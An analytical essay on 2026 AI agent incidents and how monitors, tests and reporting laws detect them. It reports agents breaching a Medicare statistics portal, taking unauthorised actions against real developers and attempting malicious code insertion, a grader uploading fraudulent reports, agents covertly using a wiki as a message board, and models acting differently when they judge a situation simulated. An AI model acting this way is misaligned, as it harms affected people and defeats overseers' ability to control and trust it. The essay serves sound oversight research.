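By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. It learned of three of the latest four only in August or September. An AI monitor can also fail in the same ways as the systems it checks. In one of the latest four cases, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and the AI model that graded its work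 did not consistently mark this as wrong. In the most recent of the 19 cases, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a series of delays in the Medicare case. An agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

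The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed its incident much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran, so the alarm came from general network monitoring. A maintainer of the software project had separately refused the code.

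Nine of the ten runs with incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, or 21% of its 43 runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%. The interval should be wider because some agents found and used what others had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Five of the other models had no such incidents in 44 combined runs, which shows only that their combined rate was probably below about 7%.

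In May, METR had already catalogued 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions, according to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic had also described milder forms of the same misbehaviour in its safety reports. But treating these cases as warnings after a serious incident risks the prosecutor's fallacy, because nobody has counted how often similar behaviour occurred without a serious incident following. AISI says it accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and did not review that decision quickly enough as models improved. A preset rise in a capability index could trigger such a review without anyone having to predict an incident.

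### Incidents that nobody found

An incident that nobody notices never enters the record, so a hit rate calculated from the record is too high. Suppose 100 incidents occur and a monitor catches 40. If later investigations find 15 of the other 60, the record contains 55 incidents and the monitor appears to have caught 73% of them. If nobody investigates, the record contains only the 40 it caught, and its hit rate appears to be 100%. Because thorough investigation makes the monitor look worse, its owner has a reason not to investigate.

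The number of known AI incidents from 2026 grew as more people searched for them. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined a web security service's public records. It reported agent activity from 6 March, at least two months before any previously reported incident, and weaker evidence of activity from November 2025. It linked some of the activity to OpenAI. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable and colleagues, 2026) reported further failed hacking attempts. Smalley (2026) reported in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the security firm Asymmetric Security had traced agents to 55 websites after investigating for only a few days.

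Separate searches can be used to estimate how many incidents everyone has missed. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so its hit rate is about 50%, and its 15 finds imply a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five are missing. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams tend to find the same conspicuous incidents, the true number missing is higher. OpenAI's internal review and the outside searches would be well suited to this comparison if both sides published complete lists.

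Delays also make recent months look calmer than they were. If half of incidents come to light within two months, an analyst should roughly double the count for a month that ended two months ago. So although OpenAI's cases are concentrated in May and June, this does not show that its models behaved better afterwards. They may have, since the company has blocked internet access during training and testing, which should reduce the number of incidents. But it has also extended its monitoring to all of those runs, which should increase the share of incidents it finds.

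Some known incidents also reach the public record late. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents using the site as a message board. According to TechRadar, the company replied that no clear standard existed for reporting this kind of misbehaviour. In September it published a voluntary reporting framework with six initial reports.

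### Planting incidents to test a monitor

Reading a random sample of transcripts is a poor way to find out what a monitor misses. In the earlier example, the monitor misses one harmful task per million tasks, so someone who reads 10,000 unflagged tasks has about a 1% chance of finding a missed one. The owner can instead plant known incidents among the ordinary tasks and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches all of 29 independent planted incidents, its hit rate for incidents of that kind is probably above 90%. As with abilities produced on purpose in training, the result applies to real cases only if the planted ones resemble them.

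Real incidents provide the most realistic tests of a monitor. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on its own incidents and found that those designed to block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others. These tests don't show whether the monitors would catch other kinds of incidents, and Anthropic had studied the incidents before it tested the monitors. Outside testers can add cases that a monitor's owner did not think of. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring within three weeks.

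A planted transcript tests only the monitor. To learn how often a model misbehaves, researchers have to place the model in a staged situation, which it may recognise as a test. If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, then only about 100 of 1,000 tests without a failure are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises from 0.3% to 3%.

A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test, if it concludes that nobody can be harmed. In one exercise recreating parts of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time. In a simulation of the original Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the situation was simulated. Because the situation was in fact simulated,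 Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to the real world.

Harmful actions in a test should not be dismissed just because the model called the test a simulation, since a model that mistakes real things for simulated ones in a test can also do so in the real world. In Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as simulated. In AISI's, an agent reasoned that the software platform GitHub was probably real but treated the developers on it as part of the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

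### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies have long had to warn of attacks that have few precedents. They list the signs they would expect to see before an attack, then watch for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this method, known as indications and warning, to AI systems that people can no longer restrain or correct. It distinguishes an *indicator*, a behaviour that would in theory signal a loss of control, from an *indication*, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

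The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The indications then determine a warning level:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
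| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

Naming the evidence in advance makes it harder to explain away later, and the method can be used before any catastrophe has occurred. But the AISI incident is hard to place on the scale. It happened in a test, which suggests level 1, yet it combined deception, manipulation and unauthorised use of outside resources, which is part of the description of level 4. The scale separates testing from the real world, but in 2026 agents under test acted on real systems. The institute's later *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* put more weight on monitoring models in use, noting that Anthropic had seen the most worrying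 behaviour only in monitored internal use.

The levels also have no probabilities attached, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. A user could fix this by assigning a probability to each level, for example a 5% chance of a serious incident within six months at level 3 and 20% at level 4. The institute expects loss of control to develop gradually. If it came suddenly, it could skip the middle levels, and the scale would give little warning.

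### How reporting laws will change the record

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The reporting period starts when the developer learns of the incident, so these laws can shorten only the delay between discovery and disclosure.

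In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 to email the agency, so the time from discovery to notification was the smaller part of the delay. If the breach had been reportable, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email, and a 72-hour limit would have required one by 15 August. Even then, the report would have gone to a US state government, which would have had to pass the warning to Australia.

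The breach would probably not have been reportable in California. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases probably don't meet these conditions, so voluntary reports and outside searches will remain the main record of less serious incidents. Those incidents matter a great deal for testing a monitor because there are more of them.

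Reported incidents may rise in 2027 simply because more of them have to be reported, so analysts should not combine the old and new figures into a single trend. A low count will be equally ambiguous, since a developer that searches less will find fewer incidents to report. Regulators could reduce the ambiguity by asking developers when each incident occurred, was discovered and was reported, how many transcripts they searched, and what share of planted incidents their monitor caught.
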